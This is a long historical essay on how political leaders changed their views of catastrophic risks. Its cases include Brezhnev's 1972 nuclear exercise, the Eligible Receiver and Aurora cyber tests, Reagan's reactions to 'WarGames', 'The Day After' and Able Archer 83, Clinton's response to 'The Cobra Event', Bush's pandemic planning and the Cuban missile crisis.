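We do not know what Malenkov privately believed during this quarrel, but Molotov's reasoning is easier to follow. He said that communists existed to overthrow capitalism, so they could not accept that a war would destroy both systems, and that "no science, no political considerations" could justify saying so. He did not argue that the bombs were weaker than Malenkov thought. This is among the clearest cases of motivated reasoning in the records of these leaders.

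### Brezhnev and the button

Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964, may have come closer than any of these leaders to experiencing a nuclear war when he took part in a military exercise in 1972. It was the last of three exercises in the early 1970s in which the Soviet General Staff assumed an American first strike, according to Andrian Danilevich, a general on that staff (National Security Archive, *Record of Interview*, 1992). Brezhnev's prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and his defence minister, Andrei Grechko, joined him.

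The officers first presented the results of their computer models. After the American attack, the armed forces would be reduced to a thousandth of their strength, 80 million Soviet citizens would be dead, and 85 percent of the country's industry would be gone. Radiation in the European part of the country would be several times the lethal level. The exercise also included three real missile launches with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev had to press a button at the right moment. Danilevich, who was standing next to Grechko, says Brezhnev was pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely just an exercise.

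Danilevich says that Brezhnev and Kosygin were "visibly terrified" by the figures, which they heard before the button came into it, although people who retell the story usually concentrate on the button. The button may have frightened Brezhnev more because it made him the person who would do the killing, but the account does not show that the figures had failed to move him.

It is also one man's memory of an event twenty years earlier. Danilevich wrote the summary of the study, so he may have exaggerated its impact, as John Dean exaggerated his own role in Nixon's meetings. His description of what happened next is easier to believe, because it reflects badly on the General Staff. He says that the summary never appeared because it was thought too damaging to morale, and that the results of the study "were buried". For later studies, the analysts added coefficients that reduced the predicted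 destruction. They assumed, for example, that some warheads would fail to explode or would miss, and that fewer would burst on the ground, where they produce the most fallout.

Such adjustments can greatly change an exercise's results. If analysts assume that 20 percent of 1,000 warheads fail and that a quarter of the rest miss, only 600 hit their targets. Some warheads really would fail, so a leader who saw only the final result could not tell whether a correction was reasonable or merely comforting. An exercise may be vivid, but its content depends on assumptions that its designers can change.

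Brezhnev's fear had little visible effect on his policies. He was already negotiating limits on missiles with the United States, in talks that had begun in 1969, so the exercise did not start his interest in arms control. Danilevich says Soviet planners responded to the terrible results by putting more weapons into a first strike, because they thought whoever struck first would win. They gave up that option around the end of the decade, when better warning systems and larger forces meant they could count on retaliating. He also says the political leadership never again took part in such an exercise. Mikhail Gorbachev, who later proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, came to one in Minsk but gave a prepared speech and left without watching it.

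Danilevich describes another leader who changed his position without seeing any display. In the early 1980s, he says, Fidel Castro pressed the Soviet Union to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained what the fallout from a Soviet attack on the United States would do to Cuba, and Castro's position changed considerably. This account is also retrospective. If it is accurate, Castro probably changed his position because the officers described the damage to his own country.

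### Two cyberattacks that officials watched

In cybersecurity the best-known demonstrations were aimed at officials, and there is little sign that either of them reached a president directly.

The first was Eligible Receiver, a surprise exercise in June 1997. Hackers from the National Security Agency played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba, according to an announcement carried by History News Network. They broke into military networks but only simulated attacks on civilian systems such as electricity. Pentagon officials had to work out what was happening. A message in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation* (1997) shows that they staffed a crisis room around the clock from 9 June. Slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe attacks that grew more violent, moved from civilian to military targets and spread from the mainland to the Pacific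 command.

The exercise had a large effect on the armed forces, and the announcement traces the later United States Cyber Command directly to it. But Bill Clinton's administration was already studying the problem. A summary published by the National Security Archive lists support for the president's commission on critical infrastructure among the exercise's follow-up tasks. In February 1998, real intruders, including two teenagers from California, broke into Pentagon computers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in a briefing that these intrusions had confirmed the exercise's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system.

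In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), Clinton described how he had come to worry about computers. He credited Vice President Al Gore "and others", news reports about hackers, and the recent incident with the defence computers. He also mentioned a novel about terrorists who shut down telephone networks, though he had forgotten its title. He did not mention Eligible Receiver. The exercise may have influenced him through officials who had taken part, but he seems to have remembered the real attack and the novel better.

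The second demonstration was the Aurora test. In March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory tested whether computer commands could destroy heavy machinery. They connected a large diesel generator to an electricity grid and sent commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. Each time the breakers closed, the generator was out of step with the grid, and the grid wrenched it back into line. The machine shook, poured out smoke and soon broke down. CNN broadcast a video of the test that September.

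It is unclear whether George W. Bush ever saw the video. Accounts of how he became alarmed about cyberattack that year credit conversations with intelligence officials and with Henry Paulson. It is therefore hard to tell from Aurora whether demonstrations work on leaders, even though the test was unusually good evidence of the danger. The generator might have survived, and the engineers would then have learned that the danger was smaller than they feared. In a film, the filmmakers choose the outcome.

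### Reagan and "WarGames"

Ronald Reagan watched "WarGames" at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. In the film, a teenager who thinks he has found a computer game breaks into the military's missile-warning computers and almost starts a world war. A few days later, at a meeting about other matters, Reagan put down his notes and asked whether anyone had seen it. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. His advisers suppressed smirks as he did so, according to MEL Magazine.

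According to Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really do this. Vessey returned a week later and said, "Mr. president, the problem is much worse than you think." Officials exchanged memos and studies for 15 months, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a secret directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

Vessey could answer within a week because other people had studied the problem for years. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* notes that the engineer Willis Ware had been warning about computer security for more than a decade. Ware had led a Pentagon task force that reported on it in 1970, and the film's writers consulted him while working on the script. In a sense, the film brought the president an official warning after thirteen years of reports had not led him to ask the question.

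So the film probably mattered, but only because it prompted Reagan to ask about the danger. It gave him no good reason to believe the danger was real, and he seems to have understood this, because he asked Vessey, who could check. Vessey was competent and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In Kingdon's terms, this was a problem finally reaching a decision-maker when specialists already had a proposal.

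We know much less about what Reagan came to believe. We have no good record of his view of computer security before the film, and the famous exchange records Vessey's opinion, not Reagan's. Many articles tell the story, but The War Zone and /Film both rely on Kaplan, so they do not confirm it independently. Signing the directive also required Reagan to give up very little. The directive gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting computers, but in 1987 Congress moved responsibility for most civilian government systems elsewhere, partly because it did not want a spy agency in charge of them. The lesson does not seem to have lasted in the White House either, since McConnell's warning still surprised Bush in 2007.

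Reagan watched another frightening film, "The Day After", that autumn. In 2023 an aide said that a "Mission: Impossible" film had added to Joe Biden's worries about AI. Such stories are popular partly because people can use them to make a president sound either human or foolish.

### Clinton and "The Cobra Event"

In Richard Preston's 1997 novel "The Cobra Event", a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. According to *Germs*, Crowley's review of a book about biological weapons, a molecular biologist at a social gathering that year urged Clinton to read the novel. It "badly spooked" Clinton, who recommended it to colleagues and to Newt Gingrich, the Republican speaker of the House. He also asked Pentagon officials whether the plot was plausible, and their answer was not reassuring.

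On 10 April 1998 Clinton held a meeting on genetic engineering and biological weapons. The White House's *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998) lists the secretaries of defence and health, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence among the participants. Seven outside experts also came, including Craig Venter, who led a genome research institute, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics. USIS's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998) reports that, according to his press secretary, Clinton had wanted to make time for a thorough briefing.

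Soon afterwards, in June, Clinton asked Congress for an extra $294 million for defences against chemical and biological attack, including the first civilian stockpile of antidotes and antibiotics. In remarks the following January, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999), he said that Congress had increased the budget for such preparations by 39 percent.

Clinton had been issuing orders on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction since 1994, three years before the novel came out, so the book is unlikely to be the only reason he built a stockpile. In 1995 a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and American officials also knew about the secret Soviet germ weapons programme. In his State of the Union address in January 1998, Clinton called for international inspections to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.

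When reporters asked Clinton in January 1999 how he had become interested in the subject, he began with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo attack, the Oklahoma City bombing and the Soviet programmes. He mentioned the novels later, saying that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong". "The Cobra Event" had especially impressed him because Preston described his sources, which seemed credible. Clinton had reason to put the attacks first, since a president would not want to admit basing policy on a thriller. He also joked that his national security adviser remembered him raising the subject six years earlier, when nobody else had thought about it. That recollection is flattering and should be treated with caution. Still, the attacks happened and the earlier orders exist, so his main claim holds up.

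Terrorism had already made him think about bombs and gas. The novel was about a redesigned germ, and it probably narrowed his attention to that part of the problem. In the same interview he imagined terrorists hiring a brilliant scientist to alter anthrax so that no existing treatment worked. He hoped that research on the human genome would let doctors identify such a germ quickly, and he said he had asked genome scientists about this. The novel seems to have led him to ask new questions of better experts, and the April meeting gave those experts several hours of influence they would not otherwise have had.

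### Bush and "The Great Influenza"

John Barry's "The Great Influenza" is a history of the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. Flu is a natural hazard, but Bush's reaction to the book is a useful comparison because much of the evidence dates from the same year.

Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, told the usual version in 2020. According to Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, Bush read an advance copy of the book at his ranch in the summer of 2005 and could not put it down. He gave it to Townsend and told her that this happened every hundred years and that they needed a national strategy. She was busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, and thought, "What?" He said it might not happen on their watch, but the nation needed the plan.

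Townsend's recollection that the book was new in the summer of 2005 must be wrong, or at least confused, since it had come out in February 2004, according to Trust for America's Health's *Covering the Pandemic Flu Threat* (2006). But the core of the story does not depend on Townsend's memory. At a press conference on 4 October 2005, Bush recommended the book and said he had read it to get "a better handle on what the decisionmaking process would be" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2005). He then talked at length about quarantines, vaccine factories and the need for other countries to report cases quickly.

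His explanation suggests that he was already worried when he opened the book, and he had good reason to be. A strain of bird flu, H5N1, had killed 32 people by the end of 2004. Bush's health department had published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004, and the departing health secretary had named pandemic flu as one of his two greatest worries. CIDRAP's *Bush suggests military-enforced quarantines for avian flu* (2005) notes that in April 2005, months before the summer holiday, Bush signed an order allowing the government to quarantine people with pandemic flu. The Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops* reported in October that the book had "heightened" his concern, which fits this record better than the idea that the book created it.

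Press coverage cannot easily explain Bush's interest, because most of it came after he had read the book. Trust for America's Health counted 294 American newspaper and agency articles about pandemic flu in August 2005 and 2,365 in October. Hurricane Katrina, which struck at the end of August, is a more serious rival explanation. His government's slow response did him great political damage, and Time's *Bush v. Bird Flu* said that, while critics were attacking him over the hurricane, he seemed eager to show how much he had been studying the flu. His health secretary said that Katrina had taught him to think about the unthinkable. Without Katrina, Bush might have read the same book and settled for a smaller plan.

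Bush announced the plan on 1 November and asked Congress for $7.1 billion (*Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 2005). Congress approved $3.8 billion in December. The Week's *Avian Flu* quotes one newspaper saying the book had "jolted him into action" and another detecting "a whiff of desperation". The work continued for about three years, and cabinet members rehearsed their roles in exercises. When a different flu virus spread from Mexico in 2009, public health experts gave Bush's planning much of the credit, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Bush Did Read All Those Books*. But later administrations let large parts of the plan lapse. Tom Bossert, who worked for Bush and later advised Donald Trump, told Good Morning America that the money and staff had become harder to justify each year.

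Of the books and films in this section, Barry's is the most likely to have changed a leader's priorities. Bush mentioned it publicly within a few months of reading it, then asked for a large sum to prepare for something that might not happen while he was in office. Unlike the novels, it describes real events, so it is some evidence that a terrible pandemic can happen, and it describes what officials got wrong in 1918. Nobody had much reason to oppose Bush's remedy, because vaccines threaten no important industry and no rival country gains if the United States stockpiles them.

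### When the danger is exaggerated

The main objection to persuading leaders with films and novels is that a vivid story moves people whether or not the danger is real. Studios make frightening films about both real and imaginary dangers. If they are equally likely to make a film whether or not the danger is real, the film has a likelihood ratio of 1, and watching it should not change a leader's estimate of the risk.

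In practice, a film probably can raise a leader's estimate of a risk without good reason, and the effect can survive a careful check afterwards. Suppose a president puts the chance of some disaster at 2 percent, then asks a general, who gives an answer that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her estimate should rise to about 9 percent. If a film had already pushed her from 2 percent to 20 percent for no good reason, the same answer would take her to about 56 percent. Most of her alarm would still come from the film, even though she sensibly consulted an expert.

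The question a leader asks also matters. Reagan asked whether something like "WarGames" could really happen, and Clinton asked whether the plot of "The Cobra Event" was plausible. Officials can truthfully answer yes to such questions about many unlikely disasters. If a leader asks how likely the disaster is, and how it compares with other dangers that need money, officials can more easily say that the risk is low or that other dangers should come first. The officials who answer may also run the programmes that would receive the money.

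Critics made this complaint about Clinton's germ policy at the time. In April 1999 Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist formerly at the RAND research institute, warned that threat assessments based on worst cases and imagined enemies could be emotionally powerful but "analytically feeble". Clinton's own estimate was more measured than his reading might suggest. In the January interview he said people should not worry much about an attack on an American city in the very near term, but a terrorist group would very probably attempt or threaten a chemical or biological attack somewhere in the next few years. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The attack was much smaller than the one in the novel, and the anthrax had not been engineered to resist treatment.

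The memory of 1918 helped Bush, but it had misled an earlier president, Gerald Ford. In 1976 scientists found a new flu virus in soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and advisers told Ford that it resembled the virus of 1918. He announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. The government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness. The pandemic never came. Ford may still have been right to act on what he knew, since a small chance of another 1918 could justify a large vaccination campaign. But the government could have made the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread before giving it to anyone, as some experts had suggested. Such an option is easy to overlook when everyone involved is thinking about 1918.

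## Ronald Reagan and nuclear war in 1983

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Ten months later, in a televised speech, he said the two governments had to talk and that reducing the risk of war was his first priority. Between the two statements, he watched a film about nuclear war, received a briefing on the American war plan and heard that people in Moscow were anxious. Some historians think these experiences changed his mind, while others think he had already held the views in the televised speech for years.

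Reagan's diary records much of what he thought from day to day. But the film, the briefing and the reports from Moscow all reached him within six weeks, so their effects are hard to separate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people |
| 10 October | Reagan watched "The Day After" at Camp David |
| 7–11 November | NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83 |
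| 16 November | Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, discussed a private channel to Soviet leaders |
| 18 November | Reagan wrote about Soviet fears of attack, and received a briefing on the nuclear war plan |
| 20 November | ABC broadcast "The Day After" |
| 16 January 1984 | Reagan gave his speech on relations with the Soviet Union |
| 14 June 1984 | Reagan wrote that the Soviets might be scared of the United States |
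| October 1985 | American officials began circulating a defector's full report on Soviet fears |

### The case for a reversal

In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer argued that the events of that autumn turned Reagan from confrontation to negotiation. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, she thinks he became increasingly aware that the quarrel with Moscow could get out of control and end in nuclear war. She points to the airliner, which raised the danger of a disaster caused by human error, and to the film and Able Archer. The timing partly supports her, because Reagan gave the speech 14 months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and so cannot have been responding to a friendlier Soviet leader.

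The evidence that the airliner influenced Reagan is weak. In a broadcast on 5 September, he said that no pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything but a civilian one, so he was describing a crime, not an accident. Seven years later, in his memoirs, he wondered whether a Soviet officer with a finger near the nuclear button might make a worse mistake. The shootdown probably was a mistake. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles cites a record, which Reagan did not have, of a private conversation in which the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East Germany's security chief that Soviet officials had been convinced it was a spy plane.

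Reagan had also feared nuclear war long before 1983. *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* (Edwards, 2018) notes that Reagan had talked about abolishing nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The historian Paul Lettow argued in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) that Reagan saw his military build-up and his plan for missile defences as steps towards abolition.

In the best-known story about the origin of these views, Reagan visited NORAD, the North American air defence command, in July 1979 and asked what the officers there could do about a single incoming missile. They told him they could track it but not stop it. Martin Anderson, an adviser who went with him, published the story in 1988, when the missile defence programme was famous and people wanted to know its origins. Another adviser, Thomas Reed, later described a similar shock in March 1982, when Reagan watched red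 dots cover a map of the United States during an exercise.

Both stories were told in retrospect, but Reagan's public statements support the general point. In an April 1982 radio address, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Miles points out that even in the "evil empire" speech, Reagan called for cutting nuclear arsenals and one day eliminating them.

He had also started looking for ways to talk to Moscow. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV*, he signed a directive on 17 January 1983 that made arms control one of four subjects to pursue with the Soviet Union. Soon afterwards he spent two hours with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. They discussed a group of Pentecostal Christians who had lived in the American embassy in Moscow for years, and that spring the Soviet government began to let them leave.

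Reagan complained in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 6 April that some of his National Security Council staff were "too hard line" and opposed any approach to the Soviets, but he wanted to try one. In July he drafted a personal reply to a letter from the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. On 7 August he noted that Andropov had answered and wanted to keep writing privately.

So Reagan did not reverse his views on whether nuclear war would be a catastrophe or whether he should negotiate, but he may have changed his mind about how the United States looked to Soviet leaders.

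### Military strength and new advisers

Robert McFarlane, who became national security adviser in October 1983, thought the January speech was part of a long-planned shift. An intelligence official recorded his view in a December 1988 memo, which the Office of the Historian later published. McFarlane said Reagan had often talked of building up American strength in his first term and returning to diplomacy in his second. This account makes a change of course look like a strategy, which is flattering to the administration. It also doesn't quite fit the dates, because Reagan met Dobrynin, wrote to Andropov and gave the speech in his first term. But the build-up probably made talks easier. NATO was about to station new American missiles in western Europe, so few people could accuse Reagan of negotiating out of weakness.

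His advisers had changed too. McFarlane's predecessor, William Clark, had tried to prevent the meeting with Dobrynin. When Shultz came to the White House in March to propose a new approach to Moscow, he found Clark and a roomful of other officials who opposed negotiations, according to American Foreign Relations. Clark left to become interior secretary, and the Senate confirmed him on 18 November, during the same weeks as the film and the exercise. His departure may well have made it easier for policy to change. It explains less about Reagan's own views, since Reagan had agreed to see Dobrynin while Clark was still in the job.

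Reagan also faced an election in November 1984. A speech about peace could reassure voters who thought he was reckless, so he had a reason to give one whatever he believed.

### The film and the war plan

"The Day After" shows a nuclear war destroying Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan wrote in his diary on the day he watched it that it was "powerfully done" and "left me greatly depressed". The entry is strong evidence that the film upset him, and it fits the idea that people respond more to the destruction of one town than to a very large number of deaths. But he already believed the lesson he wrote down, which was that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

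By 18 November Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He wrote that his administration would "take it over" and tell people it showed why "we must keep on doing what we're doing". Shultz made that case on ABC straight after the broadcast, which about 100 million people watched, according to notes published with Reagan's diary. Gizmodo quotes Shultz as saying that nuclear war was "simply not acceptable" and that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. The White House was therefore using the film to defend the policy that Reagan supposedly abandoned after seeing it.

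Also on 18 November, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and General John Vessey briefed Reagan on what Reagan called "our complete plan in the event of a nuclear attack". This was the SIOP, which the military had spent two years revising at his request. He called the briefing "a most sobering experience", but did not record any figures or say that it had changed his mind. In his memoirs he wrote that the events described in the briefing resembled those in the film, and that people at the Pentagon who thought a nuclear war was winnable were crazy. The film may have helped him to picture what the briefing described. If Reed's account is right, though, Reagan had already heard an SIOP briefing in March 1982, so the later one probably told him little new.

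### Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Nate Jones published NATO's summary of the 1983 scenario in *The 1983 War Scare* (2013). In the scenario, enemy forces had attacked along the whole front and used chemical weapons. NATO fired some nuclear weapons, failed to stop the advance, and fired more on the morning of 11 November, when the exercise ended.

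Jones thinks several features of the exercise could have alarmed Soviet intelligence. NATO was testing new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some participants mistakenly called bomber flights "strikes". The exercise was also the last part of much larger manoeuvres, for which the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. But according to NATO's summary, the nuclear part of the exercise was smaller than in previous years, and senior participants told the alliance's historian that they did not remember a scare.

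The strongest official case that Soviet fear was real is a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, based on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. The Board found that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert and that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The air units had also stopped nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. In extracts published by the Office of the Historian, the Board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack, though the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge".

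The Board began its study after a retiring general, Leonard Perroots, complained that nobody had properly investigated the episode. In 1983 he was the intelligence chief for American air forces in Europe and advised his commander not to raise their alert level in response to the Soviet alert. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known what he learned afterwards.

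Some of Perroots's evidence was indirect. One Soviet squadron had asked to leave off a piece of jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. His analysts inferred that the squadron was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticises writers who rely on Perroots's memo to present Able Archer as a near miss. But Perroots also cited a later American intelligence report that another Soviet air force had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

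Miles used archives from across the former Soviet bloc and built on earlier work by the historian Mark Kramer. He argues that nobody at the top took the idea of an imminent attack seriously. He says most accounts of the scare depend on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky remembered seeing an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no historian has found a copy. Kramer thinks Gordievsky misinterpreted unfounded rumours that KGB sources had passed on.

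Gordievsky linked the telegram to RYaN, a Soviet programme for detecting preparations for a surprise attack. Miles shows that RYaN was still mainly a research project in 1983, and that officials did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Other intelligence services in the Soviet bloc understood the exercise well. East German officers knew much of the script beforehand, and Czechoslovak military intelligence described what happened in barely more than a page.

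The most persuasive evidence for this view comes from the discussions of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee. It held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down. But at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it dealt only with domestic business, and on 24 November it mostly discussed the economy. Gorbachev, a member, later said the exercise had never come to his attention. The records come close to meeting Jacobs's conditions for treating silence as evidence, because members who feared a nuclear attack would surely have raised it. However, Andropov was gravely ill and making policy from his sickbed, and the KGB's archives remain closed to most scholars.

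Miles and Kramer are probably right that the Soviet Union did not come close to starting a war that week. Their case is weaker against the Board's more limited claim that some commanders were worried. Miles accepts that there were alerts but considers them a normal response to a large NATO exercise. He dates the end of the alert to 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. But the Board found only that the alert had ended by 11 November. In a confidential analysis from February 1984, published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression.

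### What Reagan heard about Soviet fear

Reports of Soviet fear could have influenced Reagan even if they were exaggerated. To explain his change of mind, we need to know what he heard and whether he believed it. How close the two countries came to war is a separate question that depends on what happened in Moscow, much of which he could not have known.

He might also have been right to act on a doubtful report. Suppose a president thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the other side really fears an attack. Reassuring them has little downside, while a war started in panic could kill hundreds of millions of people. So she should reassure them even though she thinks their fear is probably fake.

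On 18 November Reagan wrote that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody in Washington intended to attack. The Office of the Historian says it is unclear what prompted this. Apart from an intelligence summary of 10 November, its researchers found no document telling Reagan or other senior officials about the Soviet alert. Edwards writes that Reagan was briefed on Soviet fears of a first strike on the 18th, but the only such briefing Reagan mentioned was on America's own war plan.

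A less dramatic document may explain the diary entry. On 16 November McFarlane sent Reagan a memo before a meeting with Shultz, saying that analysts and observers recently back from the Soviet Union uniformly reported "a high level of anxiety" there. The same day, Reagan wrote that he and Shultz had discussed "a pipe line outside the bureaucracy" for contact with the Soviets. They talked again on 18 November, and the next morning Shultz, McFarlane and Vice President George H. W. Bush attended a small meeting on Soviet policy, according to records at the Reagan Library. Nobody can show that Reagan read the memo, and anxiety is not quite the same as fear of an attack. But the memo was addressed to him two days before the diary entry, and its message was similar. It was based on what travellers had noticed over several weeks, not on Able Archer.

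McFarlane gave conflicting accounts. In 1988 he said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either "paranoid in strange ways we could not let bother us" or pretending to be afraid in order to intimidate the West. He also said these reports had not shaped policy. In a 2009 interview, cited by the National Security Archive (2013), he recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November. The earlier account seems more reliable, because American intelligence did not know the full extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise.

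Reagan's diary contradicts what McFarlane said in 1988, as the National Security Archive argues, but only partly. In both, Reagan considers the Soviets paranoid, but in the diary he also wants to do something about their paranoia. The State Department removed McFarlane's memo and Perroots's account from the official history in 2025.

American intelligence agencies were telling the White House that Soviet fear of an attack was mostly propaganda. The CIA reported on 30 December 1983 that Moscow did not appear to expect a military confrontation soon. In January Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, wrote that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate war and were more worried that the military balance would turn against them in five to ten years. If Reagan thought they were afraid of an attack, he was disagreeing with his experts, as he later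 did about Gorbachev's intentions.

Reagan was still unsure whether Soviet leaders feared the United States. On 14 June 1984, after receiving a letter from Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, he wrote that it supported his idea that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". He wanted to meet Chernenko face to face to find out.

Five days later the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memo arguing that some of the Soviet fear might be genuine. For example, the Soviet military had delayed troop rotations and had not sent its trucks to help with the harvest. Casey reasoned that someone who is bluffing wants to burden an opponent without taking on much of a burden himself, whereas these measures were a heavy burden on the Soviet Union.

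Suppose a president thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Soviets' fear is real, or odds of 1 to 4. Soviet officials would talk anxiously whether they were afraid or bluffing, so their words should hardly change her estimate. If they are four times as likely to keep their trucks back from the harvest when they are afraid, that decision should raise her estimate to even odds, or 50 percent. Casey's argument was good, but he made it too late to explain what Reagan wrote on 14 June. The day after Casey sent the memo, two of his analysts advised him to tell colleagues that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger.

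Gordievsky escaped to Britain in 1985, and American officials began circulating his full report that October, a month before Reagan first met Gorbachev. According to a book cited by the National Security Archive, Reagan read Gordievsky's 50-page paper from beginning to end, which he seldom did. The paper may have strengthened his belief that the fear was real, but it came too late to explain the speech of January 1984. Britain had passed on some of Gordievsky's information earlier, but McFarlane denied that it had caused the change in policy.

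### Which encounter the records support best

Reagan had expressed his fear of nuclear war before 1983, so it does not count as an update that year. The film and the SIOP briefing affected him strongly, but he did not write that either had changed his view of the danger or of what to do about it.

There is better evidence that Reagan changed his mind about Soviet fear of the United States. In a handwritten letter to Leonid Brezhnev in April 1981, he wrote that no evidence supported the charge that the United States threatened Soviet security. He wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues had at first assumed Soviet leaders considered an American first strike unthinkable. His diary entries of November 1983 and June 1984 record a different view, which he seems to have adopted gradually. In the student essay *Able Archer 83, Near Nuclear Catastrophe*, Enck sorted Reagan's statements by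 date and could not find a clear point at which his attitude changed.

The mid-November reports of Soviet anxiety are more likely to have changed Reagan's beliefs than anything else he encountered that autumn. They probably reached him through McFarlane's memo and through talks with Shultz, whom he trusted. This counts somewhat against the prediction that leaders respond most to vivid experiences, although "The Day After" may have made him more receptive to the reports. Able Archer may also have contributed, but no record from the time shows that he connected it with Soviet fear.

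There is little sign that the new belief led Reagan to give anything up. The January speech was useful in an election year, and he kept deploying missiles in Europe and paying for research on missile defence. In 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, which hurt him politically because many conservatives opposed it. But by then he was dealing with Gorbachev, and his long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons could explain the treaty just as well as the new belief.

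## Crises and accidents that leaders lived through

Reagan learned about Soviet fears from memos and conversations. Other leaders have had to manage a nuclear crisis or a disaster themselves, and Jervis would expect this to affect them more than any report. But leaders who sound alarmed afterwards may have been afraid already, or may be using the event to justify something they already wanted to do.

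### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Sherwin (2020) writes in *Inside JFK's Decisionmaking During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy agreed that morning that the United States would have to bomb the missiles and invade the island. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

By 19 October, when Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he was arguing for the blockade. He told them, according to the tape of the meeting, that an attack on Cuba would give Khrushchev a clear line to take West Berlin. The United States would then have no option but to fire nuclear weapons, "which is a hell of an alternative". General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, assured him that the Soviet Union would not respond. Kennedy thought Soviet leaders would have to respond if the United States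 killed a lot of Russians. He also said that the Soviet Union could already kill 80 to 100 million Americans, so the missiles in Cuba did not add much to the danger.

Kennedy had heard such figures in his 1961 briefings. He had changed his mind about how easily an air strike could start a nuclear war, but nothing on the tape suggests that he now thought such a war would be worse than he had supposed. He also had practical reasons to prefer a blockade. Morgan (2023) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* that the general in charge of tactical aircraft told Kennedy on 21 October that even a large strike would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles. A blockade would give Khrushchev time to think, and Kennedy could still bomb later.

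The discussion was less orderly than this suggests. Morgan describes a study by the sociologist David Gibson, who analysed the taped conversations of Kennedy's advisers. Gibson found that they reached agreement on the blockade partly by ceasing to discuss its risks, including the risk that if it failed, they would have to bomb missiles that were by then ready to fire.

On 27 October both leaders discovered that they did not fully control their own forces. An American U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole on a routine flight strayed over the Soviet Union. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that Soviet fighters went up to shoot it down and that American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off from Alaska. Kennedy learned about the fighters only afterwards. When he heard that the plane was missing, he said, "There's always some son of a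 bitch that doesn't get the word." The same day a Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot. Khrushchev had forbidden this, but a general on the island authorised it because he thought an American invasion was about to begin.

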